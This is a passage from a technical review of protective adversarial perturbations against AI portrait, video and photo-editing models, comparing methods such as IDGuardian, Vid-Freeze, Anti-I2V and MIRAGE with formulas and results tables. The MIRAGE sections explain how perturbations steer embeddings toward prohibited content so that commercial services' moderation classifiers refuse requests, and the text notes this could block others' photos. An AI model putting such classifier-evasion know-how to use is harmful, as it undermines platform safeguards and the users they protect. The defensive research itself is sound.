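$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}=\cos\big(f_{\text{FaceNet}}(x),f_{\text{FaceNet}}(x+\delta)\big)+\cos\big(f_{\text{CLIP}}(x),f_{\text{CLIP}}(x+\delta)\big)$$

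The second part brings back the denoiser, using a version of IP-Adapter for Stable Diffusion XL as the surrogate. At each step, IDGuardian adds noise to the clean photo's latent and runs the denoiser twice, once with the clean face features $e$ and once with the perturbed features $e'$. The difference between the two predictions gives a direction:

$$S=-\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\big(\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e')-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,e)\big)$$

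IDGuardian enlarges $S$ to the size of the photo, scales both parts to equal length and updates the perturbation with their combined sign:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\left[\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}}{\|\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}}\|_2}-\frac{S_{\text{up}}}{\|S_{\text{up}}\|_2}\right)\right]$$

It takes 200 steps of 0.005 under a budget of 8/255, which took 47 seconds per photo.

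The second part has a weak justification. $S$ is a direction for latent values, and IDGuardian simply treats three latent channels as red, green and blue. The shortcut of Xue and colleagues left out the denoiser's Jacobian but still passed the gradient back through the encoder. IDGuardian leaves out both. (Both parts are also zero when $\delta=0$, where the published algorithm starts, so in practice the attack needs a small random start.)

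The second part still helped in every test. For InfiniteYou, a portrait generator built on FLUX, similarity was 0.477 with the encoder loss alone and 0.301 with both parts. Replacing $S$ with a random pattern of the same coarseness would show whether the denoiser's direction matters or any coarse pattern would work as well.

Xiong and colleagues used 50 people from VGGFace2 and averaged the similarities from ArcFace, FaceNet and a third recognition network. They did not test InstantID:

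| Generator | No protection | AdvDM | IDProtector | IDGuardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP-Adapter | 0.382 | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.036 |
| IP-Adapter Plus for SDXL | 0.582 | 0.398 | 0.425 | 0.126 |
| BLIP-Diffusion | 0.336 | 0.260 | 0.263 | 0.220 |
| Infinite-ID | 0.675 | 0.542 | 0.603 | 0.444 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.327 | 0.227 | 0.240 | 0.142 |
| DreamBooth | 0.525 | 0.337 | 0.402 | 0.336 |
| InfiniteYou | 0.673 | 0.563 | 0.541 | 0.301 |

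IDProtector does much worse here than in its own paper. It reduces similarity by only 20% under InfiniteYou, while it had achieved 70% under InstantID. AdvDM, which has no face-recognition objective, beats it on six of the seven generators, though often by very little. The small 224 by 224 pixel photos probably favour AdvDM. DreamBooth is also an unfair test of IDProtector, because DreamBooth doesn't use a face encoder.

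The measured protection also depends on which recognition network scores the similarity. Under IP-Adapter, IDProtector reduced similarity by 39% according to ArcFace but by only 13% according to FaceNet. Under Infinite-ID, the reductions were 22% and 8%. On a third set of photos, which Xiong and colleagues scored with ArcFace alone, IDProtector beat AdvDM on five of the seven generators. Some of IDProtector's effect therefore seems specific to ArcFace, as expected, since the attack targets ArcFace's own vector. IDGuardian attacks FaceNet directly, so including FaceNet improves its average in the same way, but IDGuardian also had the lowest similarity according to ArcFace, which it does not attack.

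The tests also bear on the gap between a network and PGD. IDGuardian's encoder loss alone, without the denoiser term, beat IDProtector on every generator except DreamBooth, even though it uses fewer encoders. A per-photo search can therefore outperform the network in under a minute. The 4,089 seconds that Song and colleagues report for PGD probably reflect their settings more than any minimum time the method needs. (Xiong and colleagues give the same figure for it, presumably copied.)

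IDGuardian's perturbations are less robust than its overall description suggests. On IP-Adapter Plus for SDXL, face similarity rose from 0.126 to 0.340 after JPEG compression at quality 85, to 0.376 after a light blur, and to 0.329 after the purifier IMPRESS, so each treatment removed about half of the protection. On InfiniteYou, JPEG compression raised the similarity only from 0.301 to 0.322, and blurring and IMPRESS changed it even less. For commercial services, including Seedream 4.0 and Kling-AI, Xiong and colleagues give only example pictures and describe the result as "a certain degree of defense".

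## Image-to-video models: one altered frame, many generated frames

DiffVax can protect an existing video by perturbing each of its frames. To protect a photo from an image-to-video model, someone can perturb only the photo, and that change has to affect the frames the model generates from it.

### How the first frame reaches the others

Current video diffusion models start from noise for the whole clip and denoise all the frames together, with the photo as a fixed reference. *Immune2V* (Long, Kara et al., 2026) describes two routes by which the photo enters Wan 2.1, a large open model. On the latent route, the model builds a dummy video from the photo followed by blank frames, and an encoder compresses it in both space and time. The encoder is causal, so each time slice of the latent depends only on the current and earlier frames. On the feature route, a separate image encoder, usually CLIP,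 extracts features from the photo, and these enter the denoiser through cross-attention alongside the text.

Inside the denoiser, attention carries the photo's content from the first frame to the later ones. *LETHE* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a token $m$ in a later frame can receive from the $N$ tokens of the first frame. As in FLUX.1 Kontext, the token receives a weighted average of their values, $o_m=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{mi}\,v_i$, here with the attention weights $\alpha_{mi}$ rescaled to add up to 1.

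An average can't lie outside the region that the values span. Let $R$ be the radius of the smallest ball containing all the values. For $M$ tokens in later frames, with $\bar o$ as the mean of what they read,

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|o_m-\bar o\|^2\le R^2$$

If all the values were equal, every later token would receive the same information, regardless of its attention weights. Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by shrinking the values toward their centre inside a working model. A contraction of 20% produced visible flaws in the face, and at 30% the video became blocks of colour. Random changes of the same size did much less harm. The bound alone doesn't predict this collapse, since 70% of the original spread remained. The network is evidently very sensitive to this particular change.

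Models arrange this attention differently. Stable Video Diffusion, an older model with a U-Net, has separate temporal layers in which each image position attends only to the same position in other frames. CogVideoX, a transformer, computes attention jointly across all patches of all frames. According to *I2V-DETACH*, later frames direct only 8.7% of their attention to the first frame in CogVideoX and 23.7% in the temporal layers of Open-Sora 1.2. Although the share in CogVideoX is small, later frames can attend to the first frame in every layer and at every denoising step.

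### Corruption, a different person, or no motion

A perturbed photo can corrupt the frames, turn the person into someone else, or stop the motion. Each outcome needs its own measure. Q-Align, a multimodal model trained to rate images and videos, detects corruption. Comparing the face in the photo with the face in the generated frames detects a loss of identity. Optical flow estimates how far things move between consecutive frames, though flicker also raises the estimate. Scores for consistency between frames can mislead, because a frozen video is perfectly consistent. *Anti-Prompt* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a video language model to rate the subject, its structure, its motion and visible artifacts separately.

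The outcome depends partly on how an attack changes the information later frames take from the first. LETHE makes the first frame's attention values more alike and increases attention to them, which corrupts the video. On Wan 2.1, with a budget of 16/255, it reduced face similarity from 0.82 to 0.43 and the video's Q-Align score from 0.95 to 0.50. I2V-DETACH weakens attention to the first frame and strengthens attention among the later ones. On CogVideoX this tends to produce a clean video of a different subject, but on LTX-Video the picture often collapses. Vid-Freeze aims to increase attention to the first frame while leaving its content intact, so that the later frames copy it.

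### Vid-Freeze: a video that stands still

Chowdhury, Bala and colleagues (2025), in *Vid-Freeze*, argue that a distorted video can still do harm if viewers recognise the person and the action, so they try to stop the motion. To test the idea, they overwrote the temporal attention in the second half of Stable Video Diffusion's U-Net so that every frame attended only to the first, and the videos froze or nearly froze.

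The attack looks for a perturbation with the same effect. For a clip of $F$ frames, temporal attention at each image position is an $F\times F$ table $A$, whose rows show how each frame divides its attention among all the frames. The target table $A_{\text{tgt}}$ has 1 in the first column and 0 elsewhere. The loss is the squared difference, averaged over $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freeze}}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\|A^{(\ell)}-A_{\text{tgt}}\big\|_F^2$$

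This target worked less well on CogVideoX, where attention mixes positions and frames. The loss used there is the sum of squared attention weights, $\frac1L\sum_\ell\|A^{(\ell)}\|_F^2$. Minimising it spreads attention evenly because the weights in each row must still add up to 1, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as reducing the magnitude of attention. With four tokens, for example, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) have a squared sum of 1, while four weights of ¼ have a squared sum of 0.25. The target for Stable Video Diffusion instead concentrates attention on one frame. Spreading attention evenly may freeze a video because every frame then receives much the same average. Chowdhury and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they did find that attention to the first frame increased after the attack.

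The method averages this loss over denoising steps and, for Stable Video Diffusion, over the frame rate and the motion-strength setting. Averaging over these two settings was essential. Without it, the optical flow was 1.81, compared with 0.168 in the main test. For CogVideoX, the prompt varies instead, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't average over prompts, because a representative set would be hard to define and would take a lot of computation to use. They compute the perturbation with either an empty prompt or a caption of the photo. Both perturbations froze the videos, with a flow of 0.060 for the empty prompt and 0.050 for the caption. The choice of denoising steps mattered only for Stable Video Diffusion, where drawing from roughly the first 10 of 25 steps worked best.

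The tests used 100 images per model, chosen because their unperturbed versions gave coherent videos with natural motion. PGD ran for 1,000 steps under a budget of 16/255. I2VGuard, an earlier attack that disrupts both the picture and its consistency over time, has no public code, so Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their own version:

| Model | Method | Optical flow | Consistency of subject | Human rating of protection (0–5) |
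|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | No perturbation | 0.647 | 0.990 | – |
| CogVideoX-2B | I2VGuard | 2.480 | 0.961 | 2.9 |
| CogVideoX-2B | Vid-Freeze | 0.050 | 0.989 | 4.9 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | No perturbation | 4.096 | 0.980 | – |
| Stable Video Diffusion | I2VGuard | 2.246 | 0.974 | 3.4 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Vid-Freeze | 0.168 | 0.990 | 4.5 |

Vid-Freeze reduced optical flow by 92% on CogVideoX and 96% on Stable Video Diffusion. I2VGuard nearly quadrupled it on CogVideoX, probably by causing flicker and distortion. The consistency score is useless here because it doesn't distinguish a frozen video from an ordinary one.

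A perturbation budget of 4/255 was enough to freeze CogVideoX's videos, while Stable Video Diffusion required 8/255 for reliable results. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difference to noise that Stable Video Diffusion adds to its input, which partly covers the perturbation, as in SDEdit. The protection also survived stronger JPEG compression on CogVideoX (down to quality 65) than on Stable Video Diffusion (down to quality 85). Chowdhury and colleagues did not test a diffusion-based purifier.

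If the generated video is frozen, the person is still clearly visible. That is acceptable to someone who fears being shown doing things they never did, because the clip adds nothing to the photo already online. However, whoever generated the video can see immediately that the photo is protected and try to remove the protective changes.

### Anti-I2V: colour, frequencies and inner layers

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-I2V*, want to damage both the person's identity and the quality of the video. They change how the perturbation is written into the photo as well as the objective. First they convert the photo to L\*a\*b\*, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L\*), one for green to red (a\*) and one for blue to yellow (b\*). They perturb only the two colour channels, since people notice such changes less than changes in brightness. They then express the result as a sum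 of wave patterns, using the same type of transform as JPEG but over the whole picture, and perturb the lowest 25% of frequencies. Coarse patterns should survive blurring and denoising better than fine ones. Finally, they clip every pixel value to within 16/255 of the original. (As printed, the algorithm also deletes the photo's own high frequencies before clipping, so part of the perturbation may be a slight blur.)

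The evidence for perturbing colour and frequency together is mixed. With the denoiser's training loss as the only objective, the pixel perturbation and the combined one both gave a face similarity of 0.582 on CogVideoX, although the combined one reduced video quality further (0.610 against 0.692). Colour alone (0.672) and frequency alone (0.633) hid the face less well. The combined perturbation hid the face better than the pixel one only with the full objective, where similarity was 0.46 against 0.55. Strong JPEG compression raised these values by 0.01 for the combined perturbation and 0.02 for the pixel one, so both survived it about equally well.

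The objective targets features inside the denoiser. Vu and colleagues visualised the output of each layer and found recognisable content after layer 27 in CogVideoX and layer 19 in Open-Sora, but almost none in layer 3. Write $h_j(x)$ for the normalised features of layer $j$ when the model receives photo $x$. A collapse loss makes the last three layers resemble layer 3, and an anchor loss pulls features toward those produced by an unrelated picture $y$:

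$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{collapse}}=\|h_j(x+\delta)-h_3(x+\delta)\|_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=\|h_m(x+\delta)-h_m(y)\|_2^2$$

The anchor loss also applies to layers of the encoder, so it extends PhotoGuard's encoder attack. It reduced face similarity more than the collapse loss did. Adding the collapse loss to the training loss lowered similarity from 0.582 to 0.535, while adding the anchor loss lowered it to 0.507 when applied to the encoder and 0.493 when applied to the denoiser. Applying the anchor loss to both lowered similarity to 0.484, and adding the collapse loss then lowered it by only another 0.008.

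The main face test used 1,000 identities and five videos for each. The photos were synthetic, made by an image generator from descriptions of people in real videos. The earlier methods were AdvDM, Mist, two versions of the shortcut by Xue and colleagues, and *VGMShield* (2024), which attacks a video model's encoders. All had a budget of 16/255 and 200 steps. In each cell, the values are for the clean photo, the best earlier method on that measure, and Anti-I2V:

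| Model | Face similarity | Video quality (Q-Align) |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-5B (transformer) | 0.721 / 0.554 / 0.448 | 0.802 / 0.543 / 0.532 |
| DynamiCrafter (U-Net) | 0.528 / 0.262 / 0.151 | 0.794 / 0.207 / 0.047 |
| Open-Sora 1.2 (transformer) | 0.598 / 0.493 / 0.461 | 0.782 / 0.548 / 0.554 |

Anti-I2V nearly destroyed DynamiCrafter's videos. On the two transformers, it considerably reduced both identity and video quality, but it beat the earlier methods mainly on identity, with little or no lead in video quality. Its lead on identity also shrank in a second test with full-body actions, where face similarity on CogVideoX was 0.346, compared with 0.355 for Mist.

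Perturbations computed on CogVideoX transferred well to some models. Face similarity, where lower means a stronger attack, was 0.467 on Open-Sora, about the same as after a direct attack. On the newer Wan 2.2 it was 0.439, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method. On DynamiCrafter, one version of the shortcut did slightly better than Anti-I2V (0.286 against 0.294).

Vu and colleagues left Vid-Freeze and I2VGuard out of their comparison because of memory demands or missing code. *I2V-DETACH* later compared Anti-I2V with I2VGuard, reimplementing both from details from the two groups and using a nominal budget of 8/255. Twenty people rated how faithfully CogVideoX's videos reflected the source photo on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.33 for Anti-I2V, 4.13 for I2VGuard and 1.46 for I2V-DETACH. The budget was smaller than in Anti-I2V's own paper, but that probably doesn't explain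 why Anti-I2V disrupted the videos so little, because its photos were altered more than in that paper. Their PSNR was 28.7, compared with 32.2 in the original, and was even below 30.1, the minimum possible if no pixel value changes by more than 8/255.

### Does the damage grow from frame to frame?

The model denoises all frames together, so at every denoising step the altered first frame can affect each later frame directly, without the disturbance having to pass through the frames in between. In the latent route, however, the disturbance fades with time.

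Long and colleagues attacked Wan 2.1's encoder as PhotoGuard does and compared the attacked and clean latents at each time slice. The difference was largest in the first slice and fell steadily in later ones, where the encoder sees mostly blank frames. The gradients from later slices also shrank, so PGD's updates depended almost entirely on the first. The generated videos were damaged at the start but soon recovered the original content.

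When the prompt matched the photo, it helped the attacked video move back toward the clean one over the denoising steps. Immune2V therefore combines two objectives. The first pulls every time slice toward a target picture repeated throughout the clip, which kept the latent disturbance strong in all slices. The second makes the perturbed photo affect the denoiser as a mismatched prompt would.

At a perturbation budget of 32/255, Immune2V made the subject less consistent and the motion less smooth than PhotoGuard's encoder attack did. But both attacks reduced the average similarity between the photo and the frames by about the same amount, from 85.0 without a perturbation to 73.6 with Immune2V and 73.4 with PhotoGuard. At 16/255, Immune2V reduced it only to 83.6. The clips had 17 frames, so these results don't show what happens over a longer video.

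This slice-by-slice measurement covers the encoder's latent, not the finished frames. Neither Vid-Freeze nor Anti-I2V reports how damage varies with frame number. Chowdhury and colleagues come closest by plotting each frame's latent in two dimensions during denoising. The frames of an ordinary clip spread out on this plot, while those of a frozen clip end up close together. For Anti-I2V, a plot of face similarity against frame number would show how the damage changes over the clip, but Vu and colleagues report only whole-clip averages.

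### Tests on a commercial model

The papers that introduced Anti-I2V and Vid-Freeze did not test them on commercial video models. *I2V-DETACH* later tested Anti-I2V on one, Luma Ray 3.2, with 30 images. On a scale up to 100, the similarity between the source photo and the generated frames was 83.6 without a perturbation, 81.5 with Anti-I2V, 79.5 with I2VGuard and 78.6 with I2V-DETACH. On the open 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, Anti-I2V reduced the similarity from 92.4 to 85.4. The test did not compare Anti-I2V with random noise, so the two-point drop on Luma Ray may not be due to Anti-I2V's design. There is no comparable result for Vid-Freeze because Chowdhury and colleagues tested it only on the models used to compute the perturbations.

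## Commercial editors: attacking the generator or its moderation classifier

The companies behind the most popular photo editors keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders can't compute a perturbation on them directly. Their services also include a moderation classifier, which locally run models usually lack. It checks uploads for disallowed content. If it flags an image, the user gets a refusal instead of a picture. Someone who wants to stop an edit can therefore attack either the generator or the classifier. *MIRAGE* tried both on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and xAI's Grok Imagine. The generator attacks had little or no effect, while the classifier attack made each service refuse more than 88% of requests.

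### Both attacks on the same services

The test used 148 pictures. A hundred came from a photo-editing benchmark and were used with its instructions. The other 48 were full-body photos of people, all with the instruction "Put this person inside an office". The pictures measured up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and every method had a perturbation budget of 16/255.

Four methods attacked the generator, using the open editor FLUX.2 Klein as the surrogate. Two were PhotoGuard's encoder and diffusion attacks. The other two were BlurGuard, which shapes the frequencies of a perturbation to make it harder to remove, and TDAE, which is designed to make perturbations transfer better.

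The classifier attack assumes that moderation classifiers rely on embeddings, the vectors in which networks such as CLIP summarise a picture's content. It perturbs the photo so that its embedding moves toward content that the services prohibit. The services' classifiers are secret, so the attack targets eight public networks at once, in the hope that the secret ones react in the same way. *MIRAGE* also tested Square Attack, which needs no gradients because it tries changes and keeps those that raise the score from OpenAI's moderation service for developers.

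| Method | Part under attack | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, diffusion attack | Generator | 7.4% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| PhotoGuard, encoder attack | Generator | 12.8% | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| BlurGuard | Generator | 9.5% | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| TDAE | Generator | 14.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Square Attack | Classifier | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| MIRAGE | Classifier | 100.0% | 88.5% | 94.0% |

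The last two rows count refusals. The others count edits that a language model judged to have failed, for instance because the editor ignored the instruction or changed the person. The table has no row for untouched photos, whose edits sometimes fail too, so the generator attacks may have had no effect. The refusals are easier to interpret because the services presumably refuse few ordinary photos, given that they refused at most 4% of those perturbed by Square Attack.

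A separate table shows that all three services refused all 48 photos of people at this budget. If both tables describe the same run, Gemini refused about 83% of the benchmark pictures and Grok about 91%.

The comparison favours the classifier attack, which ran for 5,000 steps on eight networks and randomly cropped, blurred or compressed the photo during the process, while the generator attacks ran for 200 steps on one editor. At a budget of 8/255, using four networks instead of eight reduced Grok's refusals from 75% to 52%. A generator attack computed on several editors might also do better. However, example pictures show the generator attacks ruining edits on FLUX.2 Klein itself, so they were not simply too weak.

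It is also unclear which part of each service the attack fooled, because the services moderate both uploads and output images, and the counts include refusals at either stage.

### Image processing, purification and local editing

*MIRAGE* then processed the 48 perturbed photos of people before uploading them. The table gives the share that each service still refused:

| Processing before upload | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
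|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shrinking to half size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conversion to greyscale | 89.6% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Square crop, more contrast, sharpening | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Purification with FLUX.2 Klein | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| Counter-perturbation | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

JPEG at quality 50 is a harsher test than most earlier methods faced. (Cutting out the person and pasting them onto white gave exactly the same three figures as greyscale. One of the two rows is probably a copy.)

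The purifier is an ordinary image editor instructed to denoise the photo, and more than half of the photos stayed protected after it. The counter-perturbation runs the attack in reverse on four public embedding networks and removes most of the protection. However, it also alters the photo again, and many of the edits GPT-Image then returned were poor. Counting those as failed edits raises the protection rate on GPT-Image from 8.3% to 47.9%. The same correction gives only 12.5% on Grok.

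Attacking the moderation classifier doesn't stop anyone who runs an open editor on their own computer, because there is no moderation to trigger. Grebe and colleagues give this as a reason to attack the editor itself. *MIRAGE* proposes combining both attacks in a single perturbation that triggers refusals online and disrupts one chosen local model. It shows example images where this works but gives no success rates.

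Services can also change their classifiers without notice. The published figures come from a run on June 10, 2026, and the success rate on Grok fluctuated considerably between early and mid-June.

A false alarm may have side effects that *MIRAGE* doesn't test. Social networks also moderate uploads, so a harmless photo might be blocked on the site where its owner wants to post it. Somebody could also perturb other people's pictures to keep those people from using an editing service.

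### Crossing a boundary or moving a picture

*MIRAGE* presents the classifier as the easier target. A toy example shows why it can be. Suppose a network reduces one patch of a photo to a single number $z$ between 0 and 1. A classifier refuses the photo if $z$ is above 0.5, and a decoder paints the patch with brightness $255z$. The clean photo has $z=0.48$, and a perturbation raises it to 0.52:

$$\text{classifier: allow}\to\text{refuse}\qquad\qquad\text{decoder: brightness }122\to133$$

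The same internal change reverses the classifier's decision but makes the patch only slightly brighter. To paint the patch black, the attacker would have to move $z$ by 0.48, twelve times as far.

The example depends on a photo that starts close to the boundary. With $z=0.10$, the same perturbation would achieve nothing against the classifier either. Ordinary photos do seem to lie some distance away, to judge by the refusal rates for the 48 photos of people at different budgets:

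| Service | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image | 7.1% | 50.0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 16.7% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Grok | 4.8% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 100% |

The share of photos refused rises gradually with the size of the perturbation because some photos need a larger one than others to trigger a refusal. The size needed also depends on the service and the kind of content. The main attack steered photos toward sexual content. When it steered them toward violence instead, with a budget of 16/255, Gemini refused only 27% of them, while Grok still refused 96%.

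*MIRAGE* argues that providers set the moderation classifier's boundary cautiously because producing harmful pictures is worse for them than refusing a harmless edit. That is plausible, but needless refusals also drive customers away, and providers could retrain the classifier once they know about the attack.

A generator's output can sometimes change suddenly. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an edit fails only once the photo's latent has moved past some threshold. Attention can behave this way, because a moderate change in the scores can nearly stop the model from using the photo, as in the attack on FLUX.1 Kontext. But the paper's measurements show edits changing by varying amounts, without an obvious jump. The threshold may often be the point at which a viewer decides that a gradually worsening picture is no longer usable.

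### Instructions, noise and partial success

A classifier that takes only the photo as input gives the same result whatever the instruction, while an editor's output depends on the instruction and on random noise. *MIRAGE* computed its perturbations without any instruction, and they worked with many different instructions from the benchmark, which supports the idea that the classifier's result does not depend on the instruction. However, it did not test many instructions on the same photo, and a service might classify the photo and text together.

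The contrast is also weaker than it sounds, because some generator attacks don't use the instruction either. PhotoGuard's encoder attack needs only the encoder, and the attack by Grebe and colleagues uses an empty instruction. *MIRAGE* is therefore too broad in claiming that existing methods usually require the prompt. However, an attacker cannot avoid the influence of the instruction and noise on how much damage a given shift in the latent causes.

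Commercial editors also make generator attacks harder to test. Gu and colleagues keep the noise the same between runs on open models, but a tester who has only a service's public interface generally can't. Two edits of the same clean photo may then differ, so pixel differences are weak evidence of an attack's effect.

Unless an editor refuses a request outright, failure is a matter of degree, and evaluators disagree about where it begins. Grebe and colleagues had a language model and human raters assess edits by FIBO Edit on 300 benchmark samples. The language model rated 71% of the edits successful for untouched photos and 50% after PhotoGuard's encoder attack. For the human raters, the figures were 80% and 73%. The attack therefore lowered the success rate by 21 percentage points in the language model's ratings, but by only 7 in the human ratings.

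A classifier's response also varies by degree, since it computes a score before it decides and an attack raises that score step by step, but the service doesn't show users the score. A generator shows them the whole result, so a partly successful attack on a generator can still leave them with a usable fake.

### The cost of a gradient

A gradient through a complete editor takes much more computation than one through a classifier. In the measurements of *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, PhotoGuard's diffusion attack needed 31 GB of graphics memory and about 2.1 seconds per step. The classifier attack in *MIRAGE* took 15 minutes for 5,000 steps, or about 0.18 seconds per step, even though it worked on larger photos. (The graphics cards may have differed.)

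In total, however, the classifier attack took four times as long, because it ran for 5,000 steps instead of 100. PhotoGuard's encoder attack, which leaves out most of the generator, needed 6.5 GB and about 0.08 seconds per step, less than half the classifier attack's time per step. Attacks on a generator therefore need a lot of memory and time per step only when they pass through the denoising steps.

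An attacker without access to the model's weights can estimate a gradient by submitting many slightly different photos. According to *MIRAGE*, one commercial edit takes 15 to 30 seconds, and the thousands of requests needed for one photo cost more than 50 dollars. The time and cost hinder attacks on both the generator and the moderation classifier, because an attacker can reach the classifier inside an editing service only by requesting an edit.

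### The same encoders on both sides

Both kinds of attack use PGD with similar perturbation budgets, and both exploit networks that react strongly to patterns people hardly notice. Sometimes they attack the same network. CLIP-type encoders are among the public networks used in *MIRAGE*, and IP-Adapter uses a CLIP encoder to pass a picture to Stable Diffusion. A perturbation that moves the CLIP vector may change a classifier's decision or a generator's image, depending on which model receives the vector.

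IDProtector, which spoils portraits by attacking a face-recognition network, is a similar case. The useful distinction is therefore often between attacks on an encoder, which need one short gradient computation and no instruction, and attacks on the denoiser. An attack on an editor may be of either kind.

### Claims about transfer

Perturbations for generators sometimes transfer from one diffusion model to another, and those for classifiers sometimes fail to transfer between models, although *MIRAGE* claims that only classifier perturbations transfer.

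Square Attack, which targets a classifier, led to a refusal rate of only 4% on GPT-Image, even though it had been optimised against a moderation service from the same company. It may have been too weak, since it ran for only 500 steps. Still, targeting a classifier is evidently not enough to make an attack transfer. Using several networks and varied views of the photo helped a great deal.

Perturbations that target the generator transfer between some open models. The universal perturbation computed on Stable Diffusion 1.5 gave an LPIPS between clean and perturbed edits of 0.606 on that model, 0.604 on version 1.4, 0.660 on version 2.0 and 0.527 on InstructPix2Pix. These models are closely related, so transfer between them is a much easier test than transfer to a commercial editor.

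Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, set out to improve transfer directly. Their method, TDAE, is an addition to existing attacks. It rests on an idea from research on classifiers. A perturbation may sit on a narrow peak of the attack's loss, where a slightly different model would have its peak elsewhere and the effect would vanish. On a broad plateau, the perturbation should survive such a difference. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the distance between the edits of the perturbed and the clean photo, TDAE therefore also penalises a steep gradient:

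$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\mathcal{L}(\delta)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}(\delta)\|_2$$

Differentiating the second term exactly would require second derivatives. TDAE avoids them by taking a small step $h$ along the normalised gradient $s$ and measuring how much the loss changes:

$$\|\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}(\delta)\|_2\approx\frac{|\mathcal{L}(\delta+hs)-\mathcal{L}(\delta)|}{h}$$

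Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small gradient doesn't guarantee a plateau, since the very top of a narrow peak is also level. But the step has a finite length, so it can detect some narrow peaks. The shortcut took 6.5 seconds per iteration in one test, compared with 71 seconds for an older method that averages over many neighbouring perturbations, and the results were nearly as good.

TDAE also varies the instruction. At regular intervals, it holds the photo fixed and slightly changes the numbers that represent the text to find a version that makes the edit work again. It then resumes perturbing the photo against that version. Because different editors interpret the same words differently, the photo should be protected under several interpretations.

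Zhang and colleagues added TDAE to up to five earlier attacks and tested it on 100 pictures. They computed perturbations separately on InstructPix2Pix, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3, then tried each one on all three models. LPIPS rose slightly in every case. Averaged over their tables, the increase was 0.034 on the model used to compute the perturbation and 0.019 on the others. TDAE thus seems to strengthen perturbations in general more than it improves their transfer.

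In one example, an attack on attention gave an LPIPS of 0.423 on Stable Diffusion 3 when it was computed on that model, but only 0.363 when it was computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4. TDAE raised the lower score to 0.379, closing about a quarter of the gap.

TDAE did better than the other generator attacks on all three commercial services. On Grok, the judge counted 11 failed edits out of 148 with TDAE, compared with 3 for each of the other attacks. Even if this small advantage is real, it offers little practical protection.

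### Do shared encoders explain transfer?

A perturbation may transfer because the surrogate and the target have the same or similar encoders. Many open models reuse an existing encoder. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared several autoencoders' latents for 100 photos. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and two related models gave very similar latents, while SDXL and PixArt-Σ formed a second group.

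That study was about forging watermarks, hidden marks that identify a picture as generated. Forgeries transferred better between models with similar latents, but similarity did not explain all of the transfer. This is indirect evidence about attacks on photo editors, which have a different goal.

The tables by Zhang and colleagues allow a more direct test, because they include PhotoGuard's encoder attack without the additions. The rows show where the perturbation was computed, and the columns give the LPIPS of edits on each model:

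| Computed on | InstructPix2Pix | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.322 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.365 | 0.466 | 0.326 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.338 | 0.443 | 0.380 |

InstructPix2Pix and Stable Diffusion 1.4 should have practically the same encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3 has a new one. Perturbations made with the matching encoder did better in the first and last columns, as the explanation predicts. In the middle column, however, the perturbation from Stable Diffusion 3 changed Stable Diffusion 1.4's edits slightly more than the one from InstructPix2Pix did.

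At least by this measure, then, an attack can partly transfer without a shared encoder. Separately trained encoders may have similar weaknesses because their designs and training pictures are similar. Or version 1.4's edits may change a lot under any disturbance, in which case the middle column is weak evidence about encoders. A test with random noise of the same strength would distinguish these possibilities, but the tables don't include one.

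Other factors probably contribute. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* adapts a classifier theorem that links transfer to how smoothly the surrogate responds to its input. TDAE's search for a plateau follows a similar idea, but it looks for a better perturbation rather than a better surrogate.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that perturbations of pixels transferred between image classifiers, while perturbations applied directly to a classifier's internal layers showed little or no sign of transfer. Separately trained networks receive the same pixels, but their internal values need not correspond. This suggests that moving one encoder's latent to a precise target may be a poor way to disturb a different encoder, though the result isn't conclusive for photo editors, where even an encoder attack changes pixels.

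For commercial services, the explanation remains a conjecture because they don't disclose their encoders. It fits the effects Song and colleagues reported for IDProtector on Midjourney and the portrait service Jing Gou, since open portrait generators mostly use CLIP, ArcFace or both. It also fits the success of *MIRAGE*, if the moderation classifiers build on embeddings like those of the public networks. But that attack might also transfer because different classifiers have all learned to recognise the same prohibited content, even if they share no components.

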